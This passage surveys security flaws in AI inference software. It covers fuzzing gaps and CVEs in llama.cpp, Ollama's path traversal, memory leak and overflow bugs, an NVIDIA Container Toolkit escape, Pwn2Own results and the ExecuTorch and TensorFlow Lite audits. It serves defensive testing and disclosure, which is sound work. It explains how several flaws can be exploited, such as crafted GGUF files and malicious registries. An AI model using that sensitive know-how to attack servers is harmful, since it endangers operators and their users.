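The fuzzers cover very little of the model-loading code. In both loading fuzzers, one early obstacle blocked 7,449 call sites, or about 97% of the total. Both also ran exactly 56 functions, so the cause may be the test setup rather than the contents of the files. If so, better files or more computing time would barely help until someone removed the obstacle. Another fuzzer, `fuzz_inference`, got further into the loader but still missed 94% of its call sites.

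A fuzzer for GGUF also has to access a tensor's data after loading it to catch flaws like CVE-2026-33298. The multiplication in that flaw wraps around an unsigned integer, which C does not treat as an error, so the usual checks for undefined behavior would not report it. AddressSanitizer would report the flaw only when later code accessed memory outside the tensor's allocation. A third-party fuzzer by professor-moody combines AddressSanitizer and undefined-behavior checks with about 50 structured starting files, including small valid ones.

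In July 2025, Rohlf found no fuzzer for the network backend in OSS-Fuzz, so he wrote one. The server's main loop reads commands from a socket, a connection between two programs. Rohlf created both ends of a socket inside one process, wrote the fuzzer's bytes to one end and gave the other to the server loop. Running everything in one process let the fuzzer measure which branches each message reached.

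The server crashed almost at once, mostly for uninteresting reasons. Commands sent in the wrong order caused null-pointer errors, and a client could request an enormous amount of memory for one message. Rohlf proposed fixes for the null pointers and suggested a temporary size limit so that the fuzzer could reach deeper code. OpenAI's o4-mini model sped up the analysis but did not detect that the server was disclosing memory addresses.

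### Cyera's ten flaws

Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, presented ten more llama.cpp vulnerabilities at the DEF CON 34 conference in August 2026. Most were uses of freed memory, integer overflows or out-of-bounds reads. They looked at three places where data or control passes into native code: Android apps, the HTTP server and GGUF metadata.

The researchers found the use-after-free flaws by reading the code. First they worked out how the program loads, uses and frees an object on one thread. Then they compared the steps of two threads side by side, looking for a moment when one could free an object the other still needed. If the code seemed to allow this, they wrote a test.

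In the Android sample code, the interface thread could free the model's working memory while a background thread was still generating text, for example when the user left the chat. Both threads used the same global pointers, and the existing lock didn't cover this case. A rewrite in December 2025 removed the old code, but many projects had already copied it. The replacement still has no lock in its C++ part. Tokarev and Itach give this flaw the number CVE-2026-70640, which is outside the range they list for the ten flaws, so the count may not be exact.

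The HTTP server had a similar problem with an optional feature that unloads an idle model to save memory:

1. A worker thread confirms that the server is awake and begins reading a request.
2. The main thread decides that the server is idle and frees the model, including its vocabulary.
3. The worker finishes reading the request and uses its old pointer to the vocabulary.

AddressSanitizer confirmed that one thread had freed the memory and another had used it. An ordinary single-request fuzzer would probably miss this flaw because it depends on timing. A test could pause the worker after the first step, trigger the unloading and then let the worker continue. Fixing the flaw requires the server to keep the model in memory until every request that needs it has finished.

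The flaw affects only servers that use the feature, and according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, an attacker has only a short time to exploit it. But the feature was four months old when Cyera reported the problem, so testers also need to examine new options that affect when memory is freed.

### Four levels of evidence

Security reports often move too quickly from a suspicious line of code to a claim of remote code execution. *AI Security at Scale* (Keys and Yuen, CanSecWest 2026) proposes keeping four things separate: a hypothesis from the source code, proof that the loader can reach the code, evidence of a fault in native code, and demonstrated impact.

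The method was designed for model files, but its steps also suit the server flaws:

| Step | CVE-2026-33298, tensor size | CVE-2026-43631, idle server | CVE-2026-34159, network backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hypothesis | A size calculation can wrap around | A pointer can outlive the model | An address can avoid the bounds check |
| Reachability | A GGUF file controls the dimensions | A request must overlap with unloading | A client can send the tensor to the server |
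| Native evidence | A heap overflow | AddressSanitizer reports a use after free | The server copies memory outside a valid buffer |
| Demonstrated impact | A crash | A read from an address that the attacker influenced | Commands run on the server |

Tokarev and Itach reached the result in the middle column about once in 100 attempts and went no further. They say an attacker would still have to defeat address randomization and build a convincing fake object. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) nevertheless states that attackers can execute arbitrary code. The record's score of 9.2 is based on that possible outcome, which the researchers did not demonstrate.

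Keys and Yuen also use matched negative controls, similar inputs that should not cause a fault. For the tensor-size flaw, a tester could change only the third dimension to 1. If that file also crashed the program, the overflow would not explain the crash.

The researchers found the same kinds of mistake in several projects, including vLLM, TensorFlow Lite and llama.cpp. Two parts of a program may use different data sizes or item counts, or an index may be outside its permitted range. Fields that are valid individually can be invalid in combination. In GPTQModel, a tool for compressing models, the researchers traced values from a checkpoint to an out-of-bounds read on a graphics processor.

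### Reports that end without a fix

Cyera's disclosure took more than a year. The researchers reported the first flaw, an overflow in the function that sets up a batch of tokens, on July 13, 2025. The maintainers closed that report in January 2026 without a fix. They closed the Android reports on the day they received them, because the rewrite had already removed the code, and closed the server report around May. MITRE, which runs the CVE system, never assigned CVE numbers despite months of requests. VulnCheck assigned them in May.

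Cyera checked again on June 1, 2026, with build b9445. Five of the ten flaws were still open:

- Both server flaws. The second is the same problem in routes such as `/tokenize`.
- An unchecked multiplication in the batch function.
- An overflow when the program restores a saved KV cache.
- One more that the post doesn't identify in its list of remaining risks.

Cyera published its own patches for all five. The flaws already fixed included an out-of-bounds read in the code that restores saved state. VulnCheck's record for the first server flaw, last updated on August 14, listed no fixed build and linked only to Cyera's patches. The record's range of affected builds ends at b9060, but Cyera still found the flaw in b9445, so a build number above b9060 does not mean that a server is safe. Operators can avoid the two server flaws by leaving the unloading feature off.

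Under llama.cpp's security policy, the maintainers treat flaws in the parser and much of the HTTP server as vulnerabilities, but not crashes that only deny service. In January 2026, the maintainers merged a change titled "security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". Reports must include a working demonstration, and the project rejects those written entirely by AI. According to the policy, volunteers maintain the project and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw.

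The policy also tells users not to run the network backend or the HTTP server on an untrusted network. Gerganov (2025) added that warning in April 2025 in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality (#13061)*. The policy says problems covered by its advice on secure use don't count as vulnerabilities. This seems to exclude attacks on an exposed backend, even though the backend's code is in a directory the policy covers. The HTTP server's status is less clear. ngxson (2026), a maintainer, wrote that the security program should cover servers on public networks but not features meant for a user's own machine.

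The person who reported CVE-2026-34159 argued that people will expose the backend to networks because it exists to connect machines. The maintainers respond that those networks must be trusted. The backend is off unless someone enables it when compiling llama.cpp, and it listens only locally by default. Rohlf agrees with the maintainers that nobody should put it on a public interface yet. As with Ray, the rule works only if the network is closed. The developers fixed CVE-2026-34159 regardless of the policy.

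According to NVD and Debian, GitHub issues about two of the backend flaws were closed automatically because of inactivity, so the closures don't show whether the flaws were real. A completed fix may also take time to reach everyone. In July 2025, Debian's *Bug#1109124* (2025) noted that a GGUF fix had reached the copy of ggml inside llama.cpp but not the separate ggml project, and that the newest llama.cpp no longer worked with the old ggml.

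The same gap between finding and fixing exists across open-source software. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. The Next Web reports that published CVEs grew by 45% over the previous six months, while CVEs known to be exploited grew by 10%. Maintainers therefore have many more reports to examine, most of them about vulnerabilities that attackers will probably never exploit, and no easy way to tell in advance which ones matter.

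Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities, and its backlog of unfixed findings has grown. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that maintainers had received 1,596 of the project's findings and fixed 97, or 6%. By Anthropic's November count, the share fixed had doubled to 12%, but the number without a known fix had risen from 1,499 to 4,458.

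As with the bugs PHOENIX found in PyTorch, submitting a patch can help. A researcher first reported the backend's division by zero as a security advisory, and a maintainer suggested submitting a patch instead. The maintainers merged the resulting patch, which added one check for element types with a block size of zero and is described in llama.cpp's notes for build b8464.

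## Ollama, a Go server around a C++ engine

Ollama downloads language models and runs them on the user's machine. Most of its code is in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors, but ggml and other C and C++ code from llama.cpp do the heavy arithmetic. An attacker may control a model file, the registry it comes from, or requests to Ollama's HTTP interface.

### Where Go's memory safety ends

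If a program tries to access the fifth element of a four-element list, Go's bounds check raises a panic, an error that ends the program unless the code recovers from it. Go also frees memory automatically, and only when nothing points to it, so pure Go code can't use memory after it has been freed.

These protections don't cover everything a Go program does:

- Go programs can call C functions, and Go doesn't check what happens inside them.
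- Go's `unsafe` package turns a raw memory address and a length into an ordinary-looking list. Go then checks each index against that length, even if the length is wrong.
- If two threads change the same variable at once, the program can end up with the address of one list and the length of another.
- A wrong file path or a missing password check breaks no memory rule at all.

A panic can also be useful to an attacker. In July 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's bug bounty program, disclosed in *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) that Ollama's download code used an unchecked external value as an array index. It had reported the flaw to Ollama in May 2025. In C, such a mistake might have corrupted memory, but here the listed effect is only denial of service.

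Running out of memory is worse than an ordinary panic because a Go program can't recover from it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-65315*, a GGUF file of less than 1 KB could crash Ollama by declaring enormous string lengths and array counts. Ollama reserved memory based on these values without checking them against the file's size.

### Ollama's parts

| Part | Main language | Job | What an outsider may control |
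|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Go | Answers HTTP requests, downloads models and creates new ones | Requests |
| Runner | Go and C++ | Loads one model and generates text, in a process of its own | The model file and prompts |
| Native engine | C and C++ | Calculates with tensors | Tensor sizes and other metadata |
| Registry | Runs elsewhere | Stores models for download | Everything it sends to the server |

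When a user asks for a new model, the server downloads a manifest from a registry. The manifest lists the model's files, each with a digest that should be the SHA-256 hash of the file's contents. The server downloads the files, saves them under their digests and starts a runner. It then passes prompts to the runner and returns the answers. Ollama has an official registry, but anyone can set up another one.

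Ollama has no built-in authentication, so its security depends heavily on who can reach the server. Wiz's *Probllama* reports that the standard Linux installation listens locally, while the official Docker image listens on all network interfaces. This explains why other sources disagree about the default. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) warns that Ollama listens on all interfaces, while MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) gives the default as 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Wiz found more than 1,000 exposed servers in 2024, and Cyera's figure for 2026 is about 300,000.

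### A digest that became a file path

CVE-2024-37032 is a logic error in the Go server. Wiz's researchers found it after choosing Ollama to run a model for another project and wondering how much the server trusted private registries.

The server built a file path from the digest in the manifest without checking that the digest looked like a hash. A malicious registry could supply a digest containing path components that led out of the model folder, and the server would write the downloaded file wherever they pointed. A similar manifest could make the server read a file of the attacker's choice and upload it to a registry. In the Docker image, the server ran as root, and Wiz turned the file write into remote code execution.

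According to OSV's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024), Ollama did not check that a digest consisted of "sha256" and 64 hexadecimal digits. The developers' tests now include digests that are too short, too long or begin with `../`. Ollama did verify hashes, but that can't replace a check on the path. *Lethal Language Models* (Gerste, 2025) shows progress messages from a later version in which verification comes after all the downloads, when a file could already be in the wrong place.

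Taint analysis should find this flaw by following the digest from the registry's reply to the function that creates the file, provided the analyst marks registry replies as untrusted. Ollama is the client in that exchange, so a rule that covered only incoming requests would miss the flaw. Fuzzing could also find it, with a test oracle that requires every file path to stay inside the model folder.

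Ollama's developers committed a fix about four hours after Wiz's report on May 5, 2024, and released it in version 0.1.34 three days later. Path traversal has since appeared elsewhere in the program. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026) lists two flaws in versions 0.12.10 through 0.17.5. Both involve downloading code without checking its integrity, and one is also a path traversal.

### Layer numbers that nobody checked

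The flaw that the code analysis company Sonar found in 2025 was in the runner's C++ code. Gerste's *Ollama Remote Code Execution* describes the audit, which began with a scan by SonarQube, the company's static analyzer. The scan flagged a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. The text came from a model file and the destination held only 32 bytes, so the overflow was real. But Gerste saw no dangerous use of the data it could overwrite and kept reading the code.

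The more serious flaw concerned mllama, a type of model that handles images. An mllama file gives the number of layers in the model's vision part and lists the ones that count as "intermediate". The loader made an array of yes-or-no values, one per layer, and set the listed ones to yes. It never checked that the listed numbers were smaller than the number of layers, and C++ doesn't check such an index by default, so a large number made the loader write outside the array.

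C++ stores these yes-or-no values as single bits, so the flaw let an attacker change bits from 0 to 1 but never back. Gerste used this to execute code in a build without position-independent code, a defense that places the program at an unpredictable address. Go leaves this defense off by default, but Ollama's official releases turn it on. The runner also starts as a new process for each model and parses the file right away, which gives an attacker almost no chance to learn an address first. Gerste thinks the official releases were probably exploitable but did not demonstrate it.

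Packing the values into bits also affects how well AddressSanitizer would detect the flaw. Suppose a file declares 40 layers, which fit in one 64-bit block of memory:

- Layer number 50 is invalid, but its bit is still inside the block, so AddressSanitizer reports nothing.
- Layer number 64 is just past the end and lands in the forbidden zone, so AddressSanitizer reports it.
- A very large number may jump over the forbidden zone into some other block that the program is using. AddressSanitizer may then miss it.

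A fuzzer that tried many values would still hit a detectable one quickly if it kept the rest of the file valid. Gerste needed some time just to build a working test model of a few kilobytes. A C++ library with its index checks turned on should catch all three cases. A static analyzer should check that the program compares any number from a file with the list's length before using it as an index.

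Ollama's developers removed the flaw by rewriting the mllama code in Go for version 0.7.0, which came out on May 13, 2025, two days before Sonar reported it. In Go, an invalid layer number would at worst cause a panic. Rewriting the parser is a more thorough repair than adding one comparison because it also protects against mistakes that nobody has found yet. Gerste's talk shows a second mistake in the old parser, where a function checked whether a metadata entry was an array but not whether the array contained text.

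### Bleeding Llama

CVE-2026-7482, which Cyera's researchers named Bleeding Llama, was in Go code that used `unsafe` and called C. It let an outsider obtain the contents of the server's memory, which could include other users' prompts and the operator's access keys.

The flaw was in quantization, the conversion of a model's weights to a different number format, usually a smaller one. A user can upload a GGUF file and ask Ollama to make a quantized model from it. GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a copy of the researchers' full article, follows the data through the code:

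1. The server reads each tensor's shape from the file. It multiplies the dimensions to get the number of elements.
2. The function `WriteTo` passes the tensor's data and the number of elements to a conversion function.
3. For 16-bit weights, a C function in ggml reads that many elements and converts each to a 32-bit number.
4. The server converts the result to the requested format and saves it in the new model file.

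Ollama did not compare the shape declared in the untrusted file with the amount of data. If a file declares a million 16-bit elements but contains only a thousand, the C function reads 2,000,000 bytes from a buffer of 2,000. The rest comes from adjacent memory and ends up in the new model. Ollama also lets users upload models to a registry of their choice, so the attacker could retrieve the model. PyTorch's checkpoint loader had a similar mismatch between declared and actual size.

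Separate runner processes didn't help here, because quantization took place in the server, and prompts for every model pass through the server.

The fix, in version 0.17.1, added two checks. The loader now confirms that each tensor lies within the file, and the quantizer confirms that the buffer is long enough before reading it. Either check should stop the attack described above, but the second also protects the quantizer if another part of the program supplies bad data.

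A tester could have started by searching the Go code for `unsafe`, since each use marks a place where Go's normal guarantees no longer apply. The researchers write that the flaw was in the one place where Ollama used the package. That seems too strong, because code that Gerste quotes from 2025 also used it when passing prompts to C. Still, there were evidently few enough places to review by hand.

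CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes what looks like the same flaw under a different number, CVE-2026-5757. Jeremy Brown found it with AI-assisted research. The center notified Ollama on February 9, 2026, a week after Cyera's report, but got no reply. In its note of April 22, the center wrote that no patch was available. If the two records describe the same flaw, the fix had existed for weeks by then.

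The confusion probably comes from how the fix reached the public. Ollama shared it with Cyera on February 25 and asked the researchers to request a CVE number. The researchers warned that users wouldn't know how urgent the update was if the release didn't mention security. MITRE hadn't assigned a number by late April, so the researchers turned to Echo, another organization that can issue them, and the CVE record appeared in early May. For more than two months, anyone who studied the code changes could have learned of the flaw, but most operators didn't know about it.

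### FuzzingLabs at Pwn2Own Berlin

The French security company FuzzingLabs had a similar experience reporting vulnerabilities. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz say in *Breaking AI Inference Systems* that the company found seven in Ollama between October 2024 and February 2025, including denial of service, token theft and memory errors. It submitted them through the bug bounty platform huntr. Several reports waited months for a first review, and some fixes were incomplete or unannounced.

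One of the seven, CVE-2024-12886, was in Go code. Ollama read a registry's whole reply without limiting its size, so a malicious registry could send a small compressed reply that expanded until it used up the server's memory.

Another flaw let a registry steal the token that Ollama uses to log in. According to FuzzingLabs, Ollama forwarded the token when it was redirected to another address. MITRE's *CVE-2025-51471* attributes the flaw to an address in the registry's login instructions. In either case, Ollama failed to check where it was sending the token. FuzzingLabs says it reported the flaw in December 2024, and that another company later reproduced its demonstration and got the CVE. Sharma, in *Security firm accuses rival of “stealing” its research, backdating blogs*, identifies the rival as Gecko Security, which denies the accusation. Two teams can find the same flaw independently, as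 Bleeding Llama suggests, and such disputes are harder to settle when nobody reviews a report for months.

In February 2025, the organizers of Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack fully updated products, announced a category for AI software with six targets, including Ollama. FuzzingLabs began a new audit of Ollama and, four weeks before the contest, found a heap overflow by fuzzing with malformed model files. The Go code accepted an overlong metadata field, and the C++ engine copied it into a fixed-size buffer with `strcpy`.

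This sounds like the call that SonarQube had flagged, though neither source identifies the other's bug. If so, Gerste saw little use for a bug that FuzzingLabs considered a clear path to code execution. FuzzingLabs says its exploit was nearly working, but a large rewrite of Ollama removed the bug two weeks before the contest. Since the exploit was never finished, it's hard to say who was right.

Nobody entered against Ollama at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025. FuzzingLabs attacked Triton instead. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) records that NVIDIA already knew of the bug the team used but had not patched it, and the team still earned $15,000. In the AI category, eight of ten attempts worked, but four of those eight used bugs the vendor already knew about. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz attribute this overlap to an audit before the event, in which four NVIDIA engineers found more than 20 bugs in the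 company's products.

The lack of entries is weak evidence of Ollama's security, because at least two teams had promising bugs that disappeared shortly before the contest. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) also notes that when software is updated frequently, one release can undo weeks of work on an exploit. Such releases help users who update promptly but don't protect the many servers that stay on an old version.

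At the next contest, in May 2026, David Tae and Louis Hur did exploit Ollama. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that they used two bugs, one of which had already come up in an earlier attempt, and earned $28,000. Trend Micro says the attack would have given access to the underlying host. It also reports that every team its researcher spoke to had used language models for some part of the work, and that there were many false alarms during the search for bugs.

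Duplicate reports are now common outside the contest too. On huntr's *ollama / ollama* page, a series of reports from late March 2026 about crashes in the model parser are all labeled "duplicate". Some describe overflows in string lengths and array counts, the kind of field involved in CVE-2026-65315.

### Analysis tools for Go

Go has included a coverage-guided fuzzer since version 1.18, released in 2022. A tester writes a function that takes an input, such as a string of bytes, and passes it to the code being tested. The fuzzer reports any panic or failed assertion and saves each failing input in the project's test folder, so the ordinary test suite reruns it from then on. The fuzzer would suit Ollama's GGUF parser and the function that turns digests into paths.

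However, like Atheris without extra counters, the fuzzer gets no coverage feedback from C code. Go also reports no error if that code reads a few bytes too many and returns normally. To detect such errors, the tester has to compile the C and C++ code with AddressSanitizer and build the Go program with the option `-asan`. Go then marks the areas around its own memory blocks as forbidden, so the sanitizer detects when C code runs past the end of one.

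With this setup, a fuzzer that changed tensor shapes should have found Bleeding Llama, because the C function reads elements in order and would have read into forbidden memory. Even without a sanitizer, comparing sizes might have been enough, since converting 16-bit weights to 32-bit should exactly double the size of the data. For code that is entirely in C++, such as the old mllama loader, fuzzing the C++ function directly, with coverage counters in the native code, is more efficient.

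Go's race detector, turned on with the `-race` option, detects when two threads use the same variable without coordinating and at least one of them changes it. It finds only races that occur during the run, so the test has to send overlapping requests, such as loading, using and removing a model at the same time. It also slows the program considerably. Go's garbage collection prevents most errors like the use of freed memory in llama.cpp's idle server, but it doesn't manage memory allocated by C code. The race detector doesn't check ordinary C code either, so that code needs its own thread sanitizer.

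Taint queries that share a few sources can cover several of Ollama's flaws. CodeQL and Semgrep both support Go, but an analyst would have to add some of these queries by hand.

| Untrusted value | Dangerous use | Check to require | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest in a manifest | Creating or opening a file | Exactly 64 hexadecimal digits | CVE-2024-37032 |
| Tensor shape in a GGUF file | A length given to `unsafe` or a C function | Comparison with the actual data | CVE-2026-7482 |
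| Length or count in a GGUF file | Reserving memory | Comparison with the rest of the file | CVE-2026-65315 |
| Address supplied by a registry | Sending a login token | The address belongs to that registry | CVE-2025-51471 |

A query for Go usually can't follow data into C, so the cautious approach is to treat every call to a C function as a dangerous use of the data until someone has reviewed what that function does with its arguments.

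Developers who use parts of Ollama in their own Go programs can check for known flaws more precisely than by comparing version numbers. OSV's *GO-2026-5748*, which appears to be the Go database's entry for Bleeding Llama, lists the affected functions, including `WriteTo`. Go's `govulncheck` tool uses such entries to check whether a program can call an affected function.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

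Many operators run Ollama and other inference servers in containers. A container shares the host's operating system kernel but gives a program its own view of the file system and limits what the program can do. For example, an attacker exploiting CVE-2024-37032 on a server in a properly isolated container could overwrite only the container's files. Containers normally have no access to the graphics processor (GPU), so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of Go and C programs, adds the GPU's drivers and devices as the container starts.

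To do this, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks on the host with root privileges. Whoever supplies the container image controls many of its settings. On a shared GPU cloud, that person may be a stranger who has rented computing time.

CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in how the toolkit set up a privileged hook. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz explain that an untrusted container image could set `LD_PRELOAD`, an environment variable that tells Linux to load a chosen library into a program before any other. The toolkit didn't give the hook a clean set of variables, so a library from inside the container could run as root on the host. A three-line image definition was enough to take over the machine. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

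Like the flaws in Ray and MLflow, this one involved no invalid memory access, so neither Go's checks nor a sanitizer would have helped. To find such flaws, a tester lists everything a privileged program takes from the container, such as environment variables, the working folder, file paths and links, and asks how each could influence the program. A dynamic test can start containers with unusual settings and record which files the hook opens on the host. Any library the hook loads from the container's files is a bug.

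Researchers from Wiz successfully attacked the toolkit at Pwn2Own in 2025 and earned $30,000. In 2026, two of three attempts succeeded. Childs reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who competes as chompie, needed only one bug. The other successful team, 0xDACA and Noam Trobishi, exploited a use-after-free. Pure Go code shouldn't contain that kind of flaw, so it was probably in C code or at the boundary with it. Trend Micro said in June that the details were still confidential.

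## TensorFlow Lite, MNN and ExecuTorch on phones and embedded devices

Phone apps and embedded devices run models with small C++ runtimes, such as Google's TensorFlow Lite (also called LiteRT), Alibaba's MNN and PyTorch's ExecuTorch. Someone who runs an Ollama server can update it, but a phone's owner usually doesn't know which runtime an app contains. In most published flaws in these runtimes, the attacker supplies the model file.

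### How a model reaches a device

1. A converter translates the trained model into a compact format. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI security on phones, list TensorFlow Lite's `.tflite`, Apple's `.mlmodel` and ExecuTorch's `.pte`. The converter may also merge operators or store the weights as smaller numbers.
2. The developer packages the file with the app or has the app download it later. Packaged models on Android typically sit in the app's assets folder, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025).
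3. The runtime loads the file, reserves memory for the tensors and runs the operators.
4. If the phone has a suitable accelerator, such as a graphics or neural processor, the runtime can pass operators to it through the vendor's software.

In the 2019 talk *Checking Defects in Deep Learning AI Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues described models they had found in Android apps. Some models came with the app, and others were downloaded while it was running. One app kept its downloaded models under `/sdcard`, where other apps could often write on the Android versions of the time. The talk gives examples but no counts.

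A later study used keywords to identify 56,682 apps that use AI among about 7.3 million, or 0.8%. That is probably too low, because *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) found more than twice as many AI apps as the same method by having a language model interpret the names of an app's components. Of the 1,366 AI apps in *LLMAID*'s breakdown, 46% use computer vision. The breakdown doesn't show how common on-device models are, because the study mostly chose apps whose descriptions mentioned AI and also counted apps that call a cloud service.

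### What changes for security

*react-native-executorch* (2026), an automated review by Gen Agent Trust Hub, warns that one library for building ExecuTorch apps can fetch models from any web address. The app's developer has to make sure the address is trustworthy.

Fixes also take longer to arrive, because apps usually contain their own copy of the runtime. After the maintainers fix a flaw, each app's developer has to publish a new version and users have to install it. On some embedded devices, even the model is part of the firmware. Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) point out in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* that this makes the model harder to replace with a malicious one. However, a fix may then require a firmware update.

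Developers sometimes remove checks to save storage on small devices. ExecuTorch had a build option that left out the code for verifying a model file's internal structure. If an app built this way requested verification, the runtime logged that verification was unavailable and loaded the file anyway.

Researchers have paid more attention to other attacks than to those that exploit memory errors in the runtime. The table of attacks by Huang and colleagues covers stolen models, backdoors, altered weights, adversarial inputs and inputs that waste energy, but has no category for memory errors.

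### Graph-based fuzzing of MNN

A runtime can mishandle a perfectly valid model, for example when it converts an unusual combination of operators. Luo, Chai and colleagues (2020), in *Graph-based Fuzz Testing for Deep Learning Inference Engines*, tested MNN 1.0.2 by generating such models automatically:

1. The tool chooses operators from a list of 50 that MNN supports, plus three small groups of operators that runtimes often merge or rewrite.
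2. It draws a random graph and assigns each node an operator that takes the right number of inputs.
3. It calculates shapes and settings that fit together. If two tensors of different sizes meet at an addition, it inserts operators that cut or pad them.
4. TensorFlow runs the model on random data, and the tool saves the output as a reference.
5. MNN converts and runs the same model. It passes if at least 99.9% of its output values are within 0.1% of TensorFlow's.

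Mutations add variety by adding or removing connections and operators, or by changing shapes and settings.

The tool measures progress by how thoroughly the models have used each operator, not by which lines of MNN have run. In the paper's small example, the test set included the convolution operator (100%) with every permitted number of inputs (100%) and two of three possible numbers of outputs (67%). It also connected convolution to one of three operators (33%) and covered two of ten combinations of shapes and settings (20%). The operator's coverage is the average of these five percentages, 64%.

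A tree search uses earlier results to choose the next operators. Each candidate gets the score v/n + 0.71 × √(ln N / n), where v is its number of successes, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the number of visits to the previous operator in the tree. If N is 40, an operator with 10 successes in 20 visits scores 0.80, and one with 1 success in 4 visits scores 0.93. The search picks the second operator because it has tried that one much less often.

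Testing with about 1,000 models revealed more than 40 different failures. MNN's converter crashed on almost every model that contained the TopKV2 operator. Another model corrupted MNN's memory while running. On an ARM processor, the operator that joins tensors lost some data when it had more than two inputs.

The next table shows how many different failures each version of the tool found with 400 models, averaged over ten runs.

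| Version | 5 blocks per model | 10 blocks | 15 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, with mutations | 12.0 in 1.6 hours | 20.1 in 2.7 hours | 21.7 in 3.4 hours |
| Tree search, without mutations | 16.7 in 2.8 hours | 20.2 in 4.1 hours | 19.5 in 4.5 hours |
| Tree search, with mutations | 20.1 in 2.7 hours | 31.9 in 4.1 hours | 31.2 in 4.5 hours |

The tree search clearly found more failures per model than random choice, but the difference per hour was small. With 10 blocks, the tree search found 7.8 failures an hour and random choice found 7.4. Random choice would probably have fallen further behind in a longer run, because most of its failures were repeats.

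The paper doesn't assess whether an attacker could exploit any of the failures. Its method generates only valid models, so it wouldn't test how MNN handles a deliberately malformed file.

### ExecuTorch's 2025 advisories

ExecuTorch's `.pte` files use FlatBuffers, a format that lets a program read fields from the file's bytes without unpacking them first. This saves time and memory, but a wrong offset in the file can make the program access the wrong memory address.

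The 2025 advisories all concern loading. Three involve integer overflows:

- In CVE-2025-54952, the loader reserved too little memory, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1351* (2026).
- In CVE-2025-30404, it reserved overlapping areas, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-335* (2026) describes.
- In CVE-2025-30405, it placed objects outside their reserved memory, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-332* (2026).

The other descriptions are vaguer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025) reports a heap overflow, its *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) reports a group of related buffer overflows, and its *CVE-2025-54950* (2025) reports an out-of-bounds access. OSV listed these flaws again in summer 2026, so its record numbers begin with 2026 even though the flaws are older.

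OSV rates the severity of CVE-2025-30404 at 9.8, assuming an attack over a network with no action by the user. It rates CVE-2025-54952 at 5.9, using a newer version of the severity scale and assuming a local attack that involves the user. The right assumption depends on the app, since some apps download models automatically and others never load a new one.

### The 2026 audit of ExecuTorch

Cygan and two other consultants at Trail of Bits examined ExecuTorch in January and February 2026. They reported 42 problems, including eight of high severity.

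Their fuzzer gave altered `.pte` files to the loader and tried to run any that loaded, with AddressSanitizer on. A language model wrote the first version of the test program. The fuzzer found 23 of the 42 problems, but none of the nine that the report labels integer overflows. Two of those nine were in CUDA and Vulkan code, which the test program didn't include. The fuzzer's list of useful values also contained no number above 4,096, and an overflow usually needs a very large one.

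After seeing the first overflows, the team wrote five custom Semgrep rules, which found 26 more instances of known problems. Public rules found nothing the team hadn't already reported. The report also includes a CodeQL query for overflows in bounds checks, but the query skips 64-bit arithmetic because such arithmetic rarely overflows. On a 64-bit build, the query would therefore miss one of the reported flaws, in which the program adds two 64-bit numbers that both come from a model file.

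| Mistake | Effect | How the team found it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison was the wrong way round and accepted buffers that were too small | Writes past the buffer | Fuzzing | Reverse the comparison |
| An instruction that frees a tensor didn't check the tensor's number | Can write zeros elsewhere in memory | Probably by reading the code | Check the number while loading |
| One list describing a tensor's dimensions could be shorter than another | Reads past the shorter list | Fuzzing | Compare the lengths |
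| The XNNPACK backend, which speeds up operators on CPUs, didn't verify its own part of the file | Reads outside the file's data | Fuzzing | Run the FlatBuffers verifier |
| A sum in a bounds check could overflow | Accepts an invalid position | Custom Semgrep rule | Reorder the comparison |
| A loop counted down with a number type that can't go below zero | Hangs or crashes | Probably by reading the code | Use a signed type |

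The mismatched lists are another example of the individually valid fields that Keys and Yuen warn about. The loop is different because an ordinary model could trigger it. It ran whenever XNNPACK produced 64-bit integers, for example when a pooling operator returned the positions of the largest values.

By June 25, ExecuTorch's developers had fixed 37 of the problems and partly fixed three. The loader now always checks the file's first offset, and builds include full verification by default. One of the two remaining problems is an endless loop inside XNNPACK, a third-party library. The other is that tensors have no limit on their number of dimensions, because the developers haven't agreed on a maximum.

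The consultants still advise against loading models from untrusted sources and are convinced that more high-severity flaws remain. They didn't examine the backends for Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung hardware in depth, so the audit reveals little about the code that many phones would use.

### TensorFlow Lite and other programs that read its files

TensorFlow Lite has had similar size errors. In CVE-2021-29605, a large multiplier made an allocation size negative, according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. A more recent report, *TFLite (.tflite) — Integer Overflow in Buffer offset+size Bounds Check*, describes an overflow in a bounds check that adds a position and a length from the model file. The reporter confirmed an out-of-bounds read with AddressSanitizer. TensorFlow Lite doesn't run its file verifier by default, and the verifier doesn't check those two fields.

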